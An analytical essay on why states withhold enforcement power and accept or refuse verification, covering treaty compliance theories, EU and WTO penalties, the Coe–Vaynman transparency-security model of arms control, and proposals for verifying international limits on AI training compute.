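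"On Compliance", by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, traces most treaty breaches to three causes. Treaties are often ambiguous, and governments can honestly read them differently. Some governments lack the money, officials or technical skill to do what they promised. Others need time, because a treaty may require changes that take years. The paper argues that punishment does little about any of these. In their later book, *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes called the effort to write coercive sanctions into treaties largely a waste of time, and recommended reporting, discussion and practical help. They also thought that persuasion has some force because modern states badly want to remain members in good standing of the organisations that manage international affairs.

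The United States, Russia and Libya all missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. The work was slow, expensive and dangerous, and nobody seriously suspected the Americans of wanting to keep theirs. The other members asked for regular reports and let the work continue. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. A penalty would have achieved nothing, though members probably wouldn't have imposed one on either country even if it would have helped.

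The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is a more doubtful example. The United States complained for years that its location broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. Patient discussion played a part, but American officials had also said that they would not conclude new arms agreements until the matter was settled, which amounted to a penalty.

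#### Shallow and deep agreements

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but thought it revealed very little, because governments tend to sign treaties that require only what they would have done anyway. Suppose ten countries already plan to cut a pollutant by 20 per cent and then sign a treaty requiring a cut of 15 per cent. All ten will comply without changing their plans.

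The three authors measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer larger benefits, but also larger rewards for cheating while everyone else complies. Another set of invented numbers shows why this calls for more enforcement:

| Yearly benefit to each state | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 3 | 4 |
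| A state cheats alone, for one year | 5 | 10 |
| Cooperation has collapsed | 1 | 1 |

Under the shallow treaty, a government that cheats would gain 2 this year and lose 2 in every later year, so it will comply if it values next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. Under the deep treaty, it would gain 6 and then lose 3 a year, so it will comply only if it values next year's benefits at least two-thirds as much. A government that values them more than half but less than two-thirds as much will keep the shallow treaty and break the deep one, unless somebody adds a further penalty.

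The high rate of compliance cannot settle this dispute, because both sides predict it. Better evidence would be a demanding treaty that states kept for many years without the threat of punishment. Downs and his colleagues thought such cases were rare. The two sides also had different treaties in mind. Chayes and Chayes are convincing about a poor country that files its reports late, but less so about Iraq's secret bomb programme, which did not result from misunderstanding or lack of capacity.

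#### Exclusion as a penalty

Many treaties that punish violators use no force. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *Outcasting* (2011), argued that people wrongly think of law as something police enforce. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police. Its heaviest sentence was outlawry, which deprived offenders of the law's protection and forbade others to shelter them. International bodies also rely on their members to exclude violators from the benefits of cooperation.

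The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a good example, and it required real sacrifices. It bars members from trading in the chemicals with countries that have not joined. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending production, the other members restricted its exports while international funds helped it close its factories. They treated the breach as a lack of capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would advise, but still penalized it.

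Exclusion works only if members control something the violator wants and can deny it to that country alone. Trade meets these conditions, but safety from nuclear war does not, because members cannot withhold it from one state while keeping it for themselves. They can refuse to sell reactors and fuel to a violator, but that has little effect on a government that has learned to make its own, as North Korea did.

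Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 treaties registered with the UN for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). About half had some procedure for settling disputes, but only a minority provided for punishment. Punishment clauses were more common where states had a strong temptation to cheat. This pattern supports Downs and his colleagues, since governments seem to add penalties where they think they need them. It does not show how often anyone uses the penalties, and powerful states can punish violators without a clause providing for it.

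Rivals sign fewer arms control agreements than one might expect. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Besides penalties, monitoring can also be an obstacle to agreement, because it can expose a country's weaknesses.

### Fines in the European Union

The European Union has come closest to independent enforcement power over its members, and all the theories have to account for it. Since 1993 its Court of Justice has been able to fine a member that ignores an earlier judgment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, brings the case, and no government can veto the result. Greece was the first to pay, after the Court fined it €20,000 a day in 2000 over a waste dump in Crete. In 2005 the Court fined France €20 million, plus further payments, for failing to stop the sale of undersized fish. France also paid.

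Some governments have refused to pay fines imposed by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges. In 2024 it fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking asylum law. The Commission deducted the money from funds that the EU owed the two countries. It could do this without police or soldiers because it already handled those payments.

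Realists can point out that the EU developed under American military protection, which reduced its members' fear of one another. Delegation theorists have a fuller explanation: members gain a great deal from a common market, each wants the others to obey its rules, and a fine is small compared with a national budget. The slow growth of the Court's power also matters. The Court had been giving judgments for forty years before governments allowed it to impose fines, so no single step shifted much power.

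The EU's members have been much more careful with heavier penalties. They can suspend a country's voting rights for serious breaches of the EU's basic values, but only after all the other governments agree that there is one. Poland and Hungary long promised to protect each other from suspension. The Court has almost no jurisdiction over foreign and defence policy. A member that finds the arrangement intolerable can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

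Large members have also escaped penalties that ministers had to approve. In November 2003, finance ministers declined to move France and Germany closer to a fine for running excessive deficits. The EU changed the rule in 2011 so that some deficit fines would take effect unless a weighted majority of governments voted against them. Snapback later used a similar rule. But when Spain and Portugal became liable in 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. The easier vote did not help because the Commission, which had to start the process, did not want a penalty.

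### Retaliation through the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced an older trade agreement in 1995, lets its members punish violations themselves. Under the earlier system, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. WTO members adopted a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, opposed it, so adoption was automatic in practice. If the loser did not comply, the winner could ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, which members granted under the same rule. Arbitrators limited these tariffs to the value of the trade the winner had lost.

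Under this procedure states still enforce rulings themselves, within limits set by the WTO, so it works best for large economies. In 2019 the WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on up to $7.5 billion a year of European goods over subsidies to Airbus, and the United States did so. In 2000 Ecuador won the right to retaliate for $201.6 million a year in a dispute with Europe over bananas. It never raised the tariffs, because Europeans would hardly have noticed and Ecuadorian importers would have paid more. After winning a case against American limits on online gambling, Antigua gained the right to retaliate for $21 million a year, but the United States still did not comply.

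The limit on the amount of retaliation also means that it restores the balance, in Iklé's terms, without punishing the violator. A government that breaks a rule for several years before a ruling normally faces no penalty for those years.

The WTO's dispute system depended on an Appellate Body of seven judges, whom members appointed by consensus. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their authority and making new law, and it blocked new appointments from 2017. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal needed three. A losing government can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the European Union over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. By then the EU had passed a law that let it retaliate in such cases without the WTO's permission. It had also joined China, Canada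 and others in a substitute appeals system, which the United States did not join.

The American complaint was about an agent pursuing its own aims, the risk that delegation theorists describe. Ikenberry's argument also applies, because the United States had done more than any other country to build the trade system, and turned against its judges as rulings went against American laws and China's share of world trade rose. As with snapback, the drafters had prevented a veto over the penalty but not over routine staffing decisions, so one determined government could stop enforcement without having to defend any particular violation.

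### Could states still merge their forces?

Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that states may eventually stop withholding enforcement power. He thought that people and countries want others to recognise them as equals and will fight if refused, but that as weapons become more destructive, such fights do too much harm even to the strong. He expected states to move in stages towards a common authority over organised violence, perhaps within one or two hundred years. States could keep their national armies, provided that a common body could command them to act together against a threat.

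In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney argued that people are in danger both when no government stands over them and when one government holds all the power. He thought that as weapons become more destructive, a larger area needs common restraints, and that nuclear weapons have extended this area to the whole world. But he did not want a single world army. His model was the early United States, whose states gave the central government limited powers, kept their own militias and divided authority so that nobody could easily seize it all.

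Neither argument is easy to test. Wendt's forecast allows so much time that no event in the next few decades could refute it, and the fear of nuclear war has so far produced treaties and deterrence instead of a common command. Deudney's example is a historical case in which states did pool some of their force, but the American states shared a language and a recent war of independence, and they had no strong rivalries of the kind that divided the United States from the Soviet Union. They also left open whether a state could leave, which the Civil War later settled.

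The EU's experience suggests a more modest version of the same idea, in which states pool money and law first, and perhaps force much later. Its members have been subject to fines for three decades but still keep their armies under national command.

The table sets out the main reasons for withholding enforcement power. More than one of them was usually at work in each case.

| Reason to withhold | Theory | Best supporting case |
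|---|---|---|
| A rival might dominate the force | Realism | Soviet objections to American aircraft and bases, 1947 |
| Punishment would alienate a country that the punisher needs | Realist criticism of collective security | Britain and France over oil for Italy, 1935–36 |
| Whoever gives up weapons first cannot hold the other side to its promise | Bargaining theory: commitment problems | American and Soviet timetables for atomic control, 1946–48 |
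| Permanent rules are worth a long fight over terms | Bargaining theory: holding out | The dispute over equal contributions to a UN force, 1947 |
| Governments would lose control of their own soldiers | Delegation theory | French rejection of the European Defence Community, 1954 |
| The rules might stop favouring the leading power | Self-binding | The American retreat over unpaid UN dues, 1965 |
| The breach looks minor or correctable | Compliance through management | South Korea's undeclared enrichment, 2004 |
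| Cutting off benefits costs less than using force | Outcasting | Canada's ending of nuclear aid to India after the 1974 test |

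## The conflict between transparency and security in arms control

Penalties deter cheating only if someone can detect it. States could make detection easy by opening every factory and base to inspectors, but they hardly ever do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security, since monitoring close enough to prove that a state is complying may also show a rival how to attack or coerce it.

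The argument starts from a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Arming is expensive, so rivals should be able to find an agreement that gives each the same security for less money. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they fail to do so, because a government can let others inspect its facilities to prove that it is not building missiles, even though it cannot easily prove how determined it is.

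### A deal without inspections

In the model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. Each period, they divide something worth 1, such as influence over a disputed region. New weapons would let B demand a larger share. A can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, which the model treats as one costly conflict. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A gives B a larger share than B would otherwise get.

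If B admits no inspectors, A has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the value B puts on a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapons.
- τ is the chance that A detects the work if B does it.
- S is the surplus, the amount by which a deal makes A and B together better off than having none.
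- k is the cost to B of one period's work.
- W is everything B can expect, now and later, once it has the weapons.
- V is everything B can expect if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for one period, and the left side is its expected loss. B loses the surplus if the work succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the work fails but A detects it.

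Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 0.5, k = 0.05 and W − V = 4. The right side is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.33, and the left side is 0.0475 + 0.4275τ. A therefore needs about a 66 per cent chance of detecting the work in each period.

If the weapons were worth 6 to B instead of 4, τ would have to be about 1.1, which is impossible. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless conclude that, however tempting the weapons were, close enough monitoring would always make a deal possible if it revealed nothing else. This result depends on their assumption that periods are very short, so that B has little chance of finishing a weapon in any one period. The assumption is reasonable for a battleship, but less so for a weapon that a state could finish between two inspections.

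The model also assumes that A responds when it detects cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States often does not respond, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. If B expects no response, better detection will do little to deter it from cheating.

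### What inspections add and expose

When A's own intelligence is too weak, B can admit inspectors. This raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict, since inspectors might learn where B is vulnerable. The deal still has to meet the first condition, with S and V adjusted because A could now strike while B is exposed. It also has to meet a second one:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

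Here W_A is what A can expect from a conflict while B is open to inspection, and V is defined as before. The right side is the total value of the disputed issue over time, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left side combines what A could get by exploiting the inspectors' information with what B could get by expelling them and arming. If the total exceeds 20, no division will satisfy both states.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that without a deal A can expect 14.5 and B can expect 5, or 9 once it has new weapons. The second condition then holds only if W_A is no more than about 14.65, so inspections can improve A's prospects in a conflict by only about 0.15. Suppose also that A's intelligence alone detects 30 per cent of cheating, and that each further 10 percentage points of detection shifts a fixed amount from B's prospects in a conflict to A's.

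| | Little exposure | Heavy exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Shift to A for each 10 points of detection | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Detection needed to deter B | 68% | 72% |
| Most detection that is safe for B | 100% | 55% |

A deal is possible at any level of detection from 68 per cent up if inspections expose little. If they expose a lot, they become unsafe for B long before they are thorough enough to deter it, and no deal is possible.

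An outside enforcer could make closer inspection safe by punishing A if it exploited what the inspectors had learned, which would lower W_A. But A is often a great power, and no international body has been able to punish one. Coe and Vaynman suggest a more modest remedy, a neutral monitor that reports only whether B is complying. Both states would have to trust the monitor to report violations and keep everything else secret. Such trust was difficult after American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq.

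In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that the same reasoning holds when both states can arm and inspect each other. They also point out that without a deal, B will keep inspectors out even if A already knows that B is arming, because secrecy helps B in a conflict. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state is hiding banned weapons.

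### Iraq's palaces

The security organisation that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to visit both. But the United States was backing plots to overthrow Saddam, and details of his guards and movements would have helped the plotters. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

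This explanation fits the later 1990s better than the first years, when Iraq really was hiding a biological weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. But even if the inspections had been harmless, Iraq would have had little reason to be open, because the United States refused to promise an end to sanctions.

### Battleships and bombers between the wars

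The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch because conscription gave a country large numbers of trained men it could recall, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

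Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces too, as they had in Germany after 1919. British and French officials thought those inspections had worked, although Germany was training pilots in the Soviet Union, out of the inspectors' reach. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain resisted. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France saw "the nakedness of the land", it would stop believing Britain's promise at Locarno to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

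The contrast between ships and aircraft is good evidence for the model, because the same governments were bargaining in the same years. Inspection is less clearly the reason the World Disarmament Conference failed, since Britain's positions on security guarantees and colonial bombing were unrelated to inspection.

### Satellites and missile factories

A 1951 American intelligence estimate described almost exactly the trade-off in the model: more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but reveal more American secrets. The Soviet Union made a similar point at the UN in 1959.

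Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors too. The SALT I agreements of 1972 succeeded without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. Satellite images showed launch silos but not the missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

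Satellites could not reliably follow the smaller, mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned in 1987, so the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right and could learn about stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA suggested dropping inspections altogether. One obstacle was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two had identical first stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that measured the second stage without revealing much else.

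Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the leadership judged the danger small because inspections would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power. But they call the danger severe for Britain in the 1930s, when ministers were also hiding weakness. An observer probably could not have told the two cases apart without knowing what the governments decided.

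### How they chose the cases

Coe and Vaynman picked their cases to differ in period, weapons and type of state. For Iraq and the interwar years, they considered nearly every agreement the governments might have made. The Cold War had too many possible agreements for this, so they looked at early plans for general disarmament and two pairs of similar negotiations, each pair with one failure and one success. Comparing similar negotiations helps to isolate what changed, but it cannot show how often the trade-off between transparency and security prevents agreement. For the early years, the Soviet evidence is also thin, consisting mainly of public statements.

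"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" calculates that the arms races in its case studies account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers all spending on those races, including spending that the trade-off between transparency and security did not cause. A dispute over inspecting missiles, for example, does not explain what the superpowers spent on tanks.

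### Two features of dual-use technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why some weapons are easier to limit than others when almost all of them share technology with civilian products. It classifies 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them (integration). Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and they see more that is unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

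Some technologies changed over time, so the study has 29 cases:

| Military use | Integration | Cases | Examples | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | Nuclear material, early biological weapons | Some agreements, with narrow limits or intrusive inspection |
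| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, using intelligence or restricted inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites | Almost none |

Nuclear inspections reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear plants are usually separate from other industry. This helps explain why so many states accepted IAEA safeguards despite their worries about commercial secrets.

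Satellites moved from the easiest group for arms control to the hardest. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American activities in space.

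The study also casts doubt on the explanation of SALT I in Vaynman's earlier work with Coe. On its account, rockets changed more than reconnaissance satellites did between 1964 and the early 1970s. The United States already had the satellites in 1964 and knew where the main Soviet launch sites were, but military and civilian rockets used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used surface pads.

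The researchers left out components such as microprocessors, which would have added more failures to the hardest group and made their theory look stronger than it is. But they judged the features of each technology themselves, and five cases is a small sample. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an exception in the hardest group, since governments agreed on a ban, though without a system to verify it. Governments may simply not have wanted limits on drones and cyber weapons.

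### Who decides how much verification is enough

In the 2019 model, both states know what each stands to gain or lose. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) considers what happens when a new leader or social unrest makes a rival less predictable. Governments that had relied on informal understandings may want a lightly monitored treaty as insurance. Governments that had expected the rival to cheat may risk a treaty with intensive verification. The 1987 missile treaty seems to fit the second case, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years earlier.

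Other scholars think domestic politics matters even more, because it determines how much proof a government demands. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) found that governments agreed on verification when the important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought the burdens of monitoring it were acceptable. Opponents of a treaty used the real difficulties of verification to block it.

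The talks on banning all nuclear tests are a good example. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, not the science. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. American opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a large cavity could muffle an explosion, but they tended to assume that digging one in secret would be easy.

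The American standard for verification also became stricter. In 1988 the arms negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if it detected militarily significant violations in time to deny the cheater any benefit. When the Senate considered the next major treaty, on long-range weapons, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also detect marginal violations. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how officials misused technical arguments for political ends between 1982 and 1990, when the superpowers renegotiated the monitoring of two nuclear test treaties that both had observed since 1977 without ratifying.

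Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes matter only because of the trade-off between transparency and security. If inspections revealed nothing harmful, governments could give the most suspicious critics all the monitoring they asked for. This argument holds for critics who would accept a well-monitored treaty, but not for those who oppose any treaty. Coe and Vaynman's own appendix reports that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Gallagher's history of the test ban ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete ban was not a priority, even if satisfactory verification were possible.

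## Whether AI can make verification acceptable to states

A data centre that could train a forbidden AI model may also serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency, so anyone inspecting it would see much that has nothing to do with the treaty. But computers can keep detailed records of their own work, and other computers can check those records without a person reading them. Supporters of limits on AI therefore hope for inspections that are thorough enough to trust without revealing more than states will accept, which many earlier negotiations failed to achieve.

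### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. In November 2025, four of them published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admitted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments did not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

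The draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone could use up to 10²² operations without approval. Developers would need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in mid-2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

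Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, because these have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so nobody would have to report it.

A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would run the system. It could order a developer to pause a training run, and in an emergency the director-general could change the limits for 30 days. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council would appoint the director-general, set the budget and decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council's members would also fund the agency.

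Scher and colleagues compare this Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but a body with two members and two vetoes is closer to the Security Council. The draft allows for more members later but doesn't specify who they should be.

Inspectors would have broad rights. Governments would have to keep every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities open to inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing after seeing its code and data, though they could not take any data away. The Council would approve challenge inspections of suspicious sites. If the consensus rule applies to these, as its wording suggests, either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

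Member states, not the agency, would punish violators, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which could include disabling the chips. In Article I, members promise not to impede reasonable measures against development in countries outside the treaty, so they would give up the right to shield allies outside it. This would improve on the UN Charter. But if the violator were the United States or China, the Council could not agree on a response without the violator's consent, and the other power would have to act alone or with friendly states.

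### The companies' limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

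Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to those that did not. Pachocki had been a little more definite in September. He wanted mandatory standards enforced through auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. These possible enforcers have very different powers.

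Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan offered to work on shared measures and called perplexity an excellent research tool. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan wrote that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system would need to mitigate them. The reply mainly covers how to measure models, not who would police a limit.

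In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in September that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which he called the key step for making any commitment verifiable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, which national authorities could enforce against companies. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed steps the White House had already taken to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The three steps he proposes do not include an international enforcer.

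The exchange of perplexity scores was a small experiment in transparency. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought common standards were more urgent. Anthropic then published its own figures. However, each company chose what to release, and neither had to fear an attack by the other.

### How monitoring would work

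Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. In July 2025 a group of researchers led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed to combine special monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides had checked. Together with the chip registers in the MIRI draft, their scheme might work like this:

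1. Each government lists its chips. The MIRI draft gives it 120 days to move all larger groups into declared facilities and register their location, type, number and serial numbers. It must then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.
2. Inspectors compare the chips with the register. They also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and watch the destruction of old ones.
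3. Monitoring devices in the data centre record how the chips are used. The owner keeps the records, but the other side receives a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
4. The other side chooses some of the records to check. The owner loads them into the separate data centre, whose equipment and software both governments have examined.
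5. That data centre repeats the work, confirms that it matches the fingerprints and reports only whether it broke the rules. The other government never sees the model or the data.

Repeating all the work would be very expensive, so monitors would probably check a sample, which could miss a short training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 H100s could, in theory, reach it in about three hours. If monitors repeated a random 1 per cent of its recorded hours, they would have only a 3 per cent chance of catching that run. They would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a 300-hour run, but by then the model would have received about a hundred times the legal amount of training.

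Sampling might therefore be good enough for a treaty that restricted only the largest models. A limit as low as MIRI's would require devices that could detect in real time whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in controls that could withstand secret tampering by a government. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines.

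None of this would find chips a government had not declared. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. A government could try to train a model across many small hidden sites, so monitors would also need informers, sales records and interviews with researchers.

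### What the Oxford report found

Harack and colleagues deliberately made their task difficult by assuming that developers would be able to train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms might quickly make the same chips much more useful, that armies and spies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. They then judged which agreements governments could verify at once and which after five years of serious effort.

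| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that could already be verified were mostly ones in which states give or share something, and agreements to restrain a rival's AI could not yet be verified. Harack and colleagues still thought that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years, without speculative technology, if they invested in building and installing the hardware.

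The main gap in verification is mobile devices such as drones. A mobile weapon is harder to find than a data centre, which stays in one place and needs a large power supply. The weapon's owner also does not want an enemy to examine its software. The technical problems are hard, and the political ones are probably harder. A treaty could limit the training of powerful models in data centres and still leave armies free to put smaller models into weapons.

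Their forecast depends on engineering that nobody had yet done on this scale. It is also not fully independent of the MIRI draft, since Scher worked on both. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, so a schedule that looked reasonable in July 2025 may be too slow.

### Chips and uranium

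The MIRI draft resembles the American atomic plan of 1946, whose planners wanted any unauthorised uranium mine to count as a violation, whatever the ore was for. Under the draft, a large group of undeclared chips would be illegal even if its owner used it to forecast the weather. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a government intended, which is often the hardest part of their job.

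The 1946 plan would have put the dangerous plants under international ownership, while the MIRI draft would let companies and governments keep their chips. The MIRI draft therefore relies much more heavily on inspection, and on hardware that can detect violations, which the 1946 planners thought 300 inspectors at a single plant might fail to do.

AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear material. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability shrinks by two-thirds every year, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors can notice when plutonium is missing from a store, whereas copying a trained model leaves the original in place, and the copy fits on a few storage drives. Inspectors could guard every declared chip and still not know how many copies of a model existed.

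AI also seems to belong to the group of technologies that Vaynman and Volpe consider hardest for arms control, those in wide use whose military and civilian forms look alike. Data centres are easy to see, as missile silos were, but it is as hard to tell from outside what they are doing as it is to tell whether a fermenter is making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places data centres between silos and fermenters. Monitoring hardware might make their work easier to identify, but data centres would remain just as important to the rest of the economy.

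### Would machines reveal less than inspectors?

The case for optimism starts from a weakness of human inspectors. They remember what they see, and the laboratory they inspect cannot make them forget it. An inspector who visits to count chips may notice a new cooling system or a half-finished weapon, and may report it to an intelligence agency at home, as some of UNSCOM's staff did in Iraq.

In principle, an AI system inside the jointly checked data centre could read millions of records, including secret ones, and report only that a site had complied. Both governments could examine the system beforehand, control what information left the building, and erase the system afterwards. It could read far more than any team of people, which would improve detection, and it would expose less secret information. Such a system would be close to the neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggested.

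The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory is an encouraging precedent, but its designers knew which measurement would identify a banned missile. No single measurement separates a dangerous AI model from a harmless one, so a monitor may need much more information before it can give a simple answer.

Daley responded to this hope in August 2026. He considered a deliberately demanding case, in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A joint secretariat would receive tamper-evident records of chip use and ask for access if something looked wrong. Daley argued that software able to find a forbidden run in these records could also find information the treaty was never meant to disclose.

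A series of routine compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip use might show how reliable a country's data centres are. An intelligence agency could combine these with electricity use, satellite images, hiring and scientific papers to estimate when the next model would be ready, or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. A government also has to consider what better AI might extract years later from data it hands over today.

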